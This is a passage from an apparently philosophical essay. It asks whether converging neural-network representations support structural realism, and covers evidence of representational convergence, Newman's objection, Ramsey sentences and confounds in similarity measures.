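| Language model | Local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Image model | Local | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Image model | Global | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

All four correlations fell significantly between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001. But at the strictest setting, a link hardly counts unless its two lengths agree to about one part in ten thousand, so a few coincidences could reorder the models and flatten a trend even if distances were converging. At τ = 0.1, where the results are more informative, the trend for language models has fallen by about half or more, while the trend for image models has changed much less. The evidence against convergence in distance is therefore considerably stronger for increases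 in language model size than for increases in image model size.

### A reply to both critiques

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that neither critique settles whether representations converge globally. They object to how Gröger and colleagues combine shuffling with a search for the best layers. The chance level of CKA varies by layer and is highest where the activations vary in the most directions, which need not be where two models really match.

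Suppose the best match between two models scores 0.50, at a pair of layers with a chance level of 0.10, while another pair of layers has a chance level of 0.40. Because the procedure uses the highest shuffled score across all layers, its threshold will be at least about 0.40. The calibrated score is then about 0.17, compared with 0.44 for a threshold of 0.10. If the highest chance level rises quickly with model size, calibration can reverse a trend. For the original LLaMA models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, and used Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, calibration did not reverse the trend.

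This is a good objection. Gröger and colleagues' threshold is right for deciding whether the best score could be due to chance, but it is a poor guide to how much two models have in common. But the objection doesn't seem to explain all of their results. Unbiased CKA has an average chance level of zero at every layer, so by Shi and colleagues' reasoning, calibration should barely affect its trend. Yet Gröger and colleagues report that its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Until someone explains this discrepancy, it seems best to treat global convergence as unresolved.

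Shi and colleagues' simpler objection is that the tree measure, though supposedly global, mostly repeats the local one. Provided no two distances are equal, the shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If one of these links were missing, adding it and removing a longer one would shorten the tree. At least half of the links in every tree are therefore nearest-neighbour links, as were about 88 per cent of the links that image and language models shared. This overlap would explain the correlation of 0.97. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing grows with model size.

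Shi and colleagues also discuss a third critique, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), in which Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap between image and language models falls sharply on much larger sets of items. Shi and colleagues reply that finding the same ten neighbours among a million items is a much finer test than among a thousand, because ten is 1 per cent of a thousand but only 0.001 per cent of a million. In their own tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items. This answers the objection that the original agreement was an accident of a small sample, but the agreement may be only coarse. Both models may place a picture of a cathedral near other churches, for example, but differ on which churches are closest to it.

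### Other kinds of model

Most of this evidence comes from the same 1,024 Wikipedia items and from language models released in 2022 and 2023, which are several generations old by the end of 2026. The items are captioned images, so people chose the words to fit the pictures. Agreement could be much lower on abstract subjects, which have no obvious picture. Work on other kinds of model helps show whether the pattern is more general.

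A world model predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts in it. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built world models for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and moving a rope. They used several fixed image networks to process the scenes and trained a separate predictor with the same architecture for each network. They then counted how many neighbours each predictor shared with a reference predictor based on DINOv2, an image transformer. The overlap rose on most tasks during the first ten passes through the training data for predictors based on two other transformers, SigLIP and MAE, but stayed low for those based on ResNet, a convolutional network.

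The overlap usually fell at the start of training and then recovered, so the predictors did not simply inherit this agreement from the image networks. It did not keep rising steadily when training continued for up to 50 passes. Li and colleagues attribute ResNet's low scores to its architecture, but weaker ability could be part of the explanation, since the ResNet version succeeded at a pushing task only 26 per cent of the time, compared with at least 68 per cent for every other version.

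They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three layers of another, with a small trained network between them. The combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP solved the maze 90 per cent of the time. MAE followed by SigLIP solved it 72 per cent of the time but never succeeded at a second navigation task. These successes don't require a shared geometry, because the connecting network could bend and stretch one representation to fit the other.

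In a larger comparison, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including some general language models. Some take atomic positions as input, and others take chemical formulas written as text. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model. On small molecules, a neighbour-based measure and a global measure based on distances gave closely related results. The study used only each model's last hidden layer, so its similarity scores were not inflated by a search over layers.

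The result was very different for structures unlike those in the training data. When models trained mainly on materials processed large molecules, their representations had fewer neighbours in common but higher global similarity. Edamadaka and colleagues found that nearly all the models had collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information about the molecules, so the higher global similarity was not a sign that the models represented the molecules accurately.

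Huh and colleagues argue in support of the Platonic hypothesis that strong models are alike while weak ones differ. The weaker scientific models did differ from each other on familiar materials, as this claim predicts. But on unfamiliar molecules, most of the models were both weak and alike, which does not fit it. Growing similarity is therefore evidence of shared knowledge only if the models are also getting better at something that depends on the relations in question.

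### What a structural realist could claim

For image and language models, the evidence of convergence is stronger for neighbour relations than for full geometry. More capable language models share more nearest neighbours with image models, and this trend remains after correcting for chance, for neighbourhoods of ten to a hundred items. A structural realist who claimed that the models are converging on a complete set of distances would be going beyond the evidence. The evidence for full geometry is stronger when the models are more alike, as Kapoor and colleagues' separately trained image networks were.

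Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap as their main measure before anyone had calibrated it, so this part of the hypothesis could have failed once chance similarity was removed, but it held up. A structural realist who relies on it is therefore not simply retreating to whatever survived, as a defender of Fresnel might retreat from his equations to the claim that light is some sort of wave.

Models may also converge on the order of all the distances, which requires more than shared neighbours but less than matching distances. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified case where two models learn which items tend to occur together but have different training objectives. Given enough data, if one model's squared distance between two items is D, the other's approaches 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a fixed setting. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about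 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the largest is 2.2 times the smallest instead of four times. Shi and colleagues also report that some trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions did not behave as it would suggest, so this kind of convergence is possible but not established. RSA with ranked distances would be a good test, since Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level stays near zero however wide the models are.

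A claim about order would also suit a realist better than a claim about neighbours, because the order of two distances doesn't depend on what else is in the dataset. Adding ten breeds of dog could push a wolf out of a dog's ten nearest neighbours without changing any distance, but it wouldn't affect whether the dog is closer to the wolf than to a jellyfish. If models share relations that are features of the world, such comparisons are more plausible candidates than lists of neighbours.

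## Newman's objection and its counterpart for neural networks

Structural realists think we know something about the unobservable world when we know its structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued that we then know almost nothing about it, because any collection of things has every structure its size allows. The claim that two neural networks share a structure can be empty for a similar reason, and a theorem in machine learning shows when it is.

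### Some relation orders any three things

Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know the structure of the physical world but not the relations that give it this structure. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman reduces this view to the claim that some relation, about which we know nothing else, gives the world a structure W.

Suppose W is the structure of three things in order. The claim is then that some relation orders them. This is true of Paris, a teaspoon and the planet Mars. A relation in set theory is just a list of pairs, and the list (Paris, teaspoon), (teaspoon, Mars), (Paris, Mars) puts Paris first, the teaspoon second and Mars third. We can write down this list, or any of the five others that give a different order, without learning anything about the three things.

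Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives the general proof. Take any structure, with a set of objects U and some relations among them, and any collection V with at least as many members. Pair each object a in U with a different member r(a) of V. Then for each relation R in the structure, define a relation on V:

R′ = {(r(a₁), …, r(aₙ)) : (a₁, …, aₙ) is in R}.

The chosen members of V stand in R′ exactly when their partners stand in R, so V contains a copy of the original structure, whatever the members of V are.

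Newman's argument against Russell then runs as follows:

1. If Russell is right, all we know about the external world is that some relation gives it the structure W.
2. Some relation gives the structure W to any collection with enough members.
3. So all we know about the external world is that it has enough members.
4. But physicists have discovered a good deal more than that.
5. So we know more than structure.

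The obvious reply is that Russell meant a particular relation and not just any list, but an example from Newman shows how hard it is to specify one. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is not the same as being acquainted. Requiring the relation to hold between people rather than dots would not single out acquaintance, because somebody could paint lines between the people themselves, and the group would then have two relations with the same structure.

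Newman also considers excluding "fictitious" relations, whose only property is that they hold between the particular things they relate, but someone who knows only a relation's structure cannot tell whether it is fictitious. Russell soon wrote to Newman to admit the mistake. According to Frigg and Votsis, he said he had always assumed more than structure, for example that our perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes.

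### Ramsey sentences

Worrall's structural realism is less exposed than Russell's, because it restricts only what we can know about unobservable things. To state this version precisely, structural realists often use a device that Frank Ramsey invented in the 1920s. Suppose we can write a theory as a single sentence T(P₁, …, Pₘ, Q₁, …, Qₙ), where the Ps are its terms for unobservable properties and relations and the Qs are its terms for observable ones. Its Ramsey sentence is

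∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ T(X₁, …, Xₘ, Q₁, …, Qₙ).

In words, there are some properties and relations that do everything the theory says the Ps do. The observational terms keep their meaning. The Ramsey sentence has the same observable consequences as the theory and still implies that unobservable properties exist, but doesn't identify them. Worrall thinks it captures everything in a theory that we could know.

We can adapt an example from Grover Maxwell, who brought Ramsey sentences into this debate. The theory is that some things are radium atoms and are decaying, and that if anything is a decaying radium atom, a Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties such that some things have both, and if anything has both, a Geiger counter clicks. If a counter does click, the properties of being red and being a cherry satisfy this sentence, because there are red cherries. In that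 case, the sentence is true as long as anything exists.

A real theory of radium would put many more conditions on these properties, but a general result still holds. A model of a theory is a structure in which the theory is true. Frigg and Votsis state that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable things. The result is weaker than some summaries suggest, because the Ramsey sentence is not a truth of logic. An inconsistent theory, for instance, has no models, so its Ramsey sentence is false. But if a theory has such a model, none of its claims about unobservable relations could turn out to be wrong.

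Fresnel's equations illustrate the problem. If we replace "amplitude" in the result for light at 45 degrees as Ramsey proposed, we get the claim that light has some quantity that falls to 0.092 of its original value and whose square is proportional to the light's brightness. The square root of the brightness is such a quantity, and anyone who accepts the brightness measurements already believes it exists. We therefore learn nothing from the claim about an ether, a field or anything else behind the measurements.

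William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived Newman's argument in this form in 1985. They concluded that on Russell's view "all theories with the same observational consequences will be equally true" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Worrall wanted a position between full realism and van Fraassen's empiricism. If Demopoulos and Friedman are right, a structural realist believes only what an empiricist believes, plus a claim about how many unobservable things there are. Even this claim is usually vague, because most theories have models of several different sizes.

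### Attempts to add content

The relation that orders Paris, a teaspoon and Mars seems like a cheat, because it marks no real similarity or difference between them. David Lewis suggested that some relations are more natural than others, and that only these should count when we assess a theory. Unlike our list, being denser than something is presumably natural. Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, consider this restriction and similar ones, such as counting only causal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia says they use such notions to save the Ramsey sentence, but Frigg and Votsis report that they reject these restrictions, as does Yudell's (2010) *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*.

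One difficulty is that scientists have often changed their minds about which kinds are natural, and structural realists hoped to avoid relying on such judgements. Psillos doubts that we could recognise natural relations without knowing more than structure. But a structural realist needn't say which relations are natural. The claim that some natural relation has the structure W could easily be false, so it is not empty. The harder problem is finding evidence for it, since our observations would be the same if the relation were unnatural. A structural realist would need something like the no-miracles argument to justify calling the relation natural.

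Melia and Saatsi prefer to add expressions such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language of the Ramsey sentence. The radium theory would then require a law connecting the two properties with the clicks, and no law connects red cherries with Geiger counters. Frigg and Votsis observe that this approach seems to require treating the expressions as basic and undefined, and find it unclear how Melia and Saatsi would justify this or carry it out. Yudell argues that the expressions help only if we also restrict the properties, which Melia and Saatsi wanted to avoid. The artificial property of being a "clerry", which a cherry has whenever a Geiger counter is clicking, suggests why. Necessarily, if anything is a clerry, a Geiger counter is clicking. We seem to need the distinction between natural and unnatural properties again to exclude clerries.

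Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that the Ramsey sentence gives an implausible account of a theory's structural content, even if the properties it quantifies over are restricted, because it leads to the wrong test for when two theories have the same structure.

Another proposal is to keep more of the original terms in the Ramsey sentence. "Larger" seems to mean the same thing when we apply it to molecules as when we apply it to tables we can see. Similarly, a molecule of sulphur hexafluoride is octahedral, although nobody can see it. If the sentence keeps terms like these, it includes definite claims about unobservable things, and the theorem no longer applies in its original form. For Fresnel's theory, we could keep "at right angles to". The square root of the brightness would then not make the sentence true, because it has no direction.

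This seems to be progress, though it has limits. Peter Ainsworth proved a similar theorem for the revised sentence. The revised sentence specifies which observable relations hold among unobservable things, but still nothing about relations we can never observe, such as one particle having greater isospin than another. Demopoulos similarly argues that the revised sentence is still true whenever the original theory has a suitable model.

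Ladyman thinks Newman's problem doesn't arise for ontic structural realism, because he treats relations as modal, not as lists. Modal relations include what would happen in other circumstances, which rules out the list that begins with Paris. But this reply depends on the modal account of relations, not on the thesis that structure is fundamental, so someone who rejected that thesis could also give it. Steven French and Ladyman have also suggested that the problem comes from treating theories as sentences rather than as families of models. Ainsworth answers that Newman never treated theories as sentences, and that the same difficulty arises for models.

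Votsis denies that the result does any harm. We can work out by arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but if we count two piles of objects and find 256, we still learn something about the objects. In the same way, he argues, set theory supplies every possible structure in advance, and we learn from observation which one to ascribe to the world. The comparison seems unfair, because most piles do not contain 256 objects, whereas every large enough collection has some relation with the structure W.

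Votsis can give a better answer because he also accepts Russell's principle that relations among our perceptions mirror relations among their causes. A claim about the relation that causes a pattern in our perceptions concerns one particular relation, and it could be false. But then we claim to know something about causes as well as structure. Following W. V. Quine, Votsis adds that nobody can pick out a relation in the world with complete certainty, so the ordinary realist is not much better off.

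*Cosmology as Representation* (2026) replies to Newman's objection with the example of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. The temperature of this radiation varies slightly across the sky. The paper argues that this variation is more than "some relation", because it is a precise pattern that every adequate model has to reproduce. This is true, but an empiricist also believes the temperature measurements, and Newman's objection is about whatever unobserved things cause them.

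All the replies that have some success add something to bare structure, such as laws, causes or familiar spatial relations. Newman concluded that Russell had to give up the strict division between structure and quality. That concession may be acceptable, because a realist can still hold that light involves something that really vibrates at right angles to its path while suspending judgement about what is vibrating.

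### Kornblith's theorem

Saying that two networks share a structure usually means that some permitted transformation turns one network's representation into the other's. This is also an existence claim, and it gets easier to satisfy as we permit more transformations.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that it becomes empty if we permit every invertible linear map and the layers are wide enough. Let X and Y be tables of activations for n inputs and p units. Suppose a similarity measure s ignores invertible linear maps of its first argument, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every table Z and every invertible p by p matrix A. Then if X and Y both have rank n,

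s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

A table with n rows has rank n if none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many units as inputs. If Z is Y, the theorem implies that X is exactly as similar to Y as Y is to itself, even if X and Y come from networks that have nothing in common.

To prove this, we add p − n rows to X so that all p rows are independent, and call the resulting square matrix X′. We do the same with Y to get Y′. Both matrices have inverses, so we can define A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is also invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Since multiplying X by A does not change its score under s, X and Y must have the same score.

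Two inputs and two units are enough to see the effect.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| jellyfish | (0, 10) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

The map (a, b) → (0.2a + 0.1b, 0.2a + 0.2b) turns the first network's representation into the second's, and the map (a, b) → (0.2a + 0.1b, 0.4a + 0.1b) turns it into the third's. Both maps are invertible, so a measure unaffected by such maps cannot distinguish the three networks. But "dog" and "jellyfish" are about 11.2 apart in the first network and 1 apart in the others, and their positions in the second network are reversed in the third.

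With a third word, the networks can differ. Suppose the first network places "wolf" at (5, 5), which is the position of "dog" plus half that of "jellyfish". Linear maps preserve equations like this one, so if a linear map relates the two networks, the second must place "wolf" at (1, 1) plus half of (1, 2), which is (1.5, 2). If it places "wolf" anywhere else, no linear map relates them. Representations related by an invertible linear map must share all equations of this kind, but they need not share anything else. When a layer has rank n, there are no such equations, so two networks cannot differ in this respect.

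The problem can start at n − 1 units, because CCA first subtracts the average from each column, which reduces the highest possible rank to n − 1. The comparisons between language and image models used 1,024 captioned images, and many layers in large language models have several thousand units. If the activations have the highest possible rank, CCA would give any two such layers a perfect score, even if one network were untrained or the captions were shuffled. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than their training set has images, so even the whole training set would be too small.

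Measures that ignore only rotations avoid this problem, because a rotation can't change a distance of 11.2 to 1. At the other extreme, a measure could ignore any one-to-one change in the positions of the points, however irregular.

| Permitted changes | What two networks must share | When the claim is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | Distances between inputs, and between each input and the origin | Never, with two or more inputs |
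| Invertible linear maps | Equations such as wolf = dog + ½ jellyfish | When both tables have rank n |
| Any one-to-one change | The number of different points | Whenever each network gives every input its own point |

The last row is almost exactly Newman's result. If any change is allowed, only the number of distinct points is left to discover.

### Algorithms and unrestricted translations

A similar difficulty affects claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, analyse these as claims about interventions. On their account, the network's internal states must translate into the algorithm's variables in such a way that changing a state has the effect the algorithm predicts for changing the corresponding variable.

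Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 result by Sutter and others. If any translation is allowed, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, provided that the network is large enough and its layers lose almost no information. Sutter and colleagues proved that these translations exist, but the translations are extremely complicated, and the team had trouble finding them in experiments. Geiger and colleagues compare the result with arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a careless definition almost any physical system implements any computation. They don't mention Newman, but the result closely resembles his objection.

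Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition but deny that every implementation explains what a network does. A good explanation should also predict how the network will behave on new inputs. They imagine a child who can say whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces are the same, and whether those two answers agree. If the child works in these steps, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A translation built to fit only the original cases gives us no reason to expect this.

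We can test representations in the same way, by fitting the map to some inputs and checking it on others. A linear map fitted to "dog" and "jellyfish" will always fit them, but its prediction for "wolf" may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues ran a demanding test of this kind on image and caption models, and found that a rotation fitted to images alone also aligned the captions. So even a permissive class of maps can support a substantial claim if the map has to work for inputs that weren't used to fit it.

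### What paired inputs contribute

Ordinary comparisons between networks are not empty, partly because researchers use paired inputs and so know which points correspond. The role of these inputs is analogous to that of the observational terms in a Ramsey sentence.

| | Ramsey sentence | Comparison of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept fixed | Observational terms | Which input produced each point |
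| Allowed to vary | The unobservable properties and relations | The coordinates |
| Possible restriction | Natural or causal relations only | Rotations only |
| If anything is allowed | Only the number of unobservable things is left | Only the number of different points is left |

The analogy with physics is limited because we have no independent access to the unobservable relations in physics, but we have complete access to the activations of both networks. We can check whether the networks share distances by calculating them. The claim that they do is about a specific relation, so it can be empty only if we choose a class of transformations that makes it empty. Newman's objection is more serious for the claim that the shared distances match relations in the world, because we have no equivalent record of the world to compare them with.

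Pairing the inputs is not enough to make a claim of shared structure substantial. The three networks in the example had paired inputs, and a measure that ignores linear maps still couldn't distinguish them. Restricting the allowed transformations is more effective. If only rotations are allowed, a claim of shared geometry is substantial even when nobody knows which points correspond, because most sets of distances will not match under any pairing of the points. If the distances are detailed enough, the pairing can even be worked out from them.

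### Matching networks without paired inputs

Suppose someone gives us two tables of distances without any labels. We can look for the pairing that makes the tables agree best, by choosing the reordering π that minimises

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(π(i), π(j)))².

In the first network, the three distances among "dog", "wolf" and "jellyfish" are all different. If three points in another network have the same distances, only one of the six ways to match them to the words fits. The point shared by the two shorter distances must be "wolf", and the other two can be identified by their distances from it.

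This doesn't work if the pattern is symmetrical. Here are four inputs in various arrangements, with A always at (1, 0) and B at (−1, 0). The distances are exactly the same in both networks, and we choose at random among the pairings that fit perfectly.

| Position of C | Position of D | Perfect pairings, out of 24 | Inputs paired correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 8 | 25% |
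| (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 4 | 50% |
| (0, 2) | (0, −3) | 2 | 75% |
| (0, 2) | (1, −3) | 1 | 100% |

In the first row the points form a square, and the distances give us no help at all, since we would also get a quarter right by guessing. If we had the labels, any measure of geometry would give the two networks a perfect score in every row. So a failure to match does not show that two geometries differ. It may only show that the pattern looks the same from several points of view. Real measurements also contain noise, so a pattern that is nearly symmetrical can cause the same trouble. (A theory that defined moral terms only by their relations to each other would face a similar problem.)

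Success is better evidence, because there are many ways to fail. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers for use in search. They trained a translator without paired examples, using passages embedded by one model and different passages embedded by another. The translator had to produce outputs that a second network could not distinguish from real embeddings, return each embedding to its starting point after a round trip, and preserve the relations between embeddings.

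In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction, and the researchers could match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without a mistake. A translator could have produced a realistic collection of embeddings while putting passages about medicine where passages about law belong. Since this didn't happen, the two models must share a good deal of asymmetrical structure.

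These are best cases, however, and the method presumably needs the two collections of text to cover similar subjects in similar proportions. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) describes the original procedure as computationally demanding and unstable, and obtains comparable results with a linear map. This is reassuring because a linear map has much less freedom to force a match than a large neural network.

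Kawakita and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment*, used a similar idea to compare people with language models. They had similarity ratings for pairs drawn from 93 colours, from people with typical colour vision, people with atypical colour vision, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their method looks for a table P of matching weights that minimises

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² P(i, k) P(j, l),

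so that colours with similar distances to all the others end up together. It never uses the names of the colours. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways of pairing 93 colours one to one, and a random pairing gets one colour right on average. Kawakita and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings aligned remarkably well with those of people with typical colour vision, and that GPT-3.5's aligned less well.

Colours are a good test because their arrangement could be symmetrical. If twelve hues were evenly spaced round a circle, turning the circle or flipping it over would not change any distances. There would be 24 pairings that preserved every distance, and picking one at random would match one hue in twelve correctly on average, no better than guessing. A successful match therefore suggests that the ratings are not symmetrical in this way, perhaps because colours also differ in lightness and intensity.

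The study compared answers to questions, not activations inside a network, and the models had learned from a great deal of human writing about colour. The two sets of ratings also may not describe the same relation. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that Newman's problem affects claims about the structure of experience, including how similar colours look. We can explain to people in ordinary language which relation we mean, but Kleiner doubts that we can do this with language models, since they don't use language as we do. He thinks the problem disappears if we require the relation itself, and not just the things it relates, to correspond to something in experience. The match between the ratings is informative without this requirement, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 has any experience of colour.

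## Whether a shared geometry is the structure of the world

A structural realist about neural networks has to show that the relations networks share are also relations in the world. The argument has roughly three premises:

1. Separately trained models share relations among their representations.
2. The best explanation is that these relations have a common source.
3. The common source is the world behind the training data.

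The first premise is fairly secure for neighbour relations, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found to converge even after correcting for chance. It is less secure for full geometry. The other two premises require an account of how the world's structure could get into a network, and Huh and colleagues have offered one.

### What an ideal learner would converge on

Huh and colleagues imagine the world as a sequence of separate events, each of which we can observe in several ways, such as in a photograph or a sentence. A learner receives pairs of observations. In some pairs the two events happened close together in time, and in the others they were picked at random. The learner represents each observation as a list of numbers and must use the dot product of the two lists to judge which kind of pair it has received. Researchers call this contrastive learning.

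Suppose that 2 per cent of events involve a dog and 1 per cent involve a kennel. In a random pair, the first event is a dog and the second a kennel 0.02 per cent of the time. If the figure for nearby events is 0.16 per cent, the combination is eight times as common as chance predicts. The more a combination exceeds chance, the more confident the learner should be that the events were close together. Huh and colleagues show that the ideal learner's representations satisfy

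f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where f(a) is the representation of a, P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each event on its own, and c is the same for every pair. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. It is log 8, or about 2.08, for the dog and the kennel, and negative for events that occur together less often than chance predicts.

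If every event has its own photograph and its own sentence, the photographs occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do the sentences. A learner that sees only photographs and a learner that sees only sentences must then arrive at the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels when we calculate distances, so the two learners would have the same representational geometry. No one has observed such an exact match in real models.

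The assumptions rarely hold outside the idealised world, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and one reviewer asked them how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also assumes that both learners encounter events at the same rates, but writers seldom mention the yellow of a banana that most photographs show. It covers only contrastive learners, whereas most large language models learn by predicting the next word, though Huh and colleagues cite evidence that other kinds of learner pick up similar statistics. For imperfect observations, they suggest a weaker hypothesis that models agree only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. This is more plausible, but it does not imply that all models approach one geometry.

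Even if every assumption held, the learners would converge on how often things turn up together in the data, which leaves out much of the world's structure. The formula ignores which event came first, so a world in which thunder preceded lightning could produce the same similarities. It also leaves out what would happen if somebody intervened, which realists such as Ladyman count as part of structure. Huh and colleagues add that an event can be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning", and on that reading the derivation doesn't require a world behind the data.

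"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests its idea on colours. It builds a representation from how often colours occur near each other in small photographs. The layout of this representation roughly matches the layout of colours in language models, and also matches CIELAB, a colour space whose distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The agreement between pixels and words is impressive, but colour is a poor example for a realist. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet they look fairly similar to us because of how our eyes respond to light. Cameras record colour through red, green and blue filters that suit those eyes. The models may therefore share the structure of human colour vision rather than that of light.

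### Matching geometry from different features

Two geometries can also match when the networks respond to different things. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) starts with two clusters of points and two artificial systems. The similarity of two points depends on the distance between them in one system and on the angle between them, as seen from the origin, in the other.

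| Centres of the clusters | Distance between centres | Angle between centres | Do the geometries match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° | Closely |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° | Poorly |

In the first dataset, distance and angle both separate the clusters, so we cannot tell the systems apart by comparing geometries. In the second dataset, only distance separates the clusters.

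Their main experiment used VGG-16, a convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network normally and measured how far apart the categories were in its last convolutional layer. They then marked every photograph with a single pixel whose position indicated the category, and trained further networks on the marked photographs. For some of these networks, they chose pixel positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the category distances in the normal network. For others, they chose positions with no correlation or a negative one.

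| Position of the pixels | Accuracy without the pixel | Accuracy with the pixel | RSA with the normal network, pixel present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the normal geometry | Near chance | Near perfect | About as high as between two normal networks |
| Unrelated to it | Near chance | Near perfect | Much lower |
| Negatively related to it | Near chance | Near perfect | Much lower |

The networks in the first row had learned almost nothing about what ships or dogs look like, but their geometry resembled that of a network that had learned what they look like. Without the pixel, their RSA scores were low too.

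Dujmović and colleagues obtained similar results with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Networks that relied on a small white patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. In both experiments, though, the researchers had copied the target geometry into the positions of the marks. In another study, they therefore placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of categories: animate things in one region, inanimate things in another, and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. These networks matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Networks scored significantly lower when the pixels were placed at random.

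This last study makes the problem more realistic, because dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, texture and colour, and differ from aeroplanes in all three. Networks that relied on different features could easily have similar geometries. Dujmović and colleagues say that mistakenly inferring a shared mechanism from a high score is "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments don't establish how probable it is, because nobody has measured how much of the agreement between ordinary networks arises this way.

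If structure includes what would happen in other circumstances, the pixel networks don't share the normal network's structure. Their geometry changed when the pixel was missing, whereas Fresnel's equations still hold when we change the lamp or the kind of glass. A structural realist might still welcome these results, because the networks represented the relations among categories correctly despite using the wrong features, much as Fresnel got the ratios right despite being wrong about what was vibrating.

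### Other common sources

Ordinary networks could share a geometry for several reasons other than the structure of the world. One is that some inputs already resemble each other. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in early layers, even in untrained networks, so two random networks can appear similar. Input similarity is unlikely to explain why image models and language models share a geometry, since photographs and captions have no pixels or letters in common.

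Networks may also share a geometry because they share training methods. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearities. In these networks, many different sets of weights compute the same function, and the geometry can change while the output stays the same. The paper considers two kinds of constraint, each of which fixes the geometry, but the two resulting geometries differ. So two networks may have the same geometry because they share a constraint as well as a task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), small networks each learned to report two features of varying difficulty, and their RSA scores were a biased measure of which features they shared.

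People are also a shared influence on the networks, because they decide what to photograph, what to write about and which captions to keep. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that work the way people do, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. People describe dogs and wolves in similar terms partly because the animals are similar. Human description and the structure of the world are therefore competing explanations only where our descriptions depart from the things we describe.

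Looking for the best fit is an unreliable way to identify a source. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgements of which object was the odd one out. It then used each model to generate artificial judgements and fitted all twenty models to these. The model that had produced the judgements was the best fit less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of judgements. In that study the right answer was always among the candidates, and each candidate made definite predictions. Nobody has worked out in comparable detail which geometry to expect from the world, from shared data or from human habits.

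To separate these sources, an experiment needs cases where they would lead to different geometries. Whales look more like sharks than like cows, but they are more closely related to cows. Modern text contains both facts, while much of the text written before Linnaeus classed whales as mammals in 1758 calls them fish. A model trained on protein sequences gets no information about what whales look like or what people call them. If models trained on such different data all placed whales near cows, their common source could hardly be appearance or vocabulary. But looking like a shark is also a fact about whales, so a realist should specify in advance which relation the models are supposed to recover.

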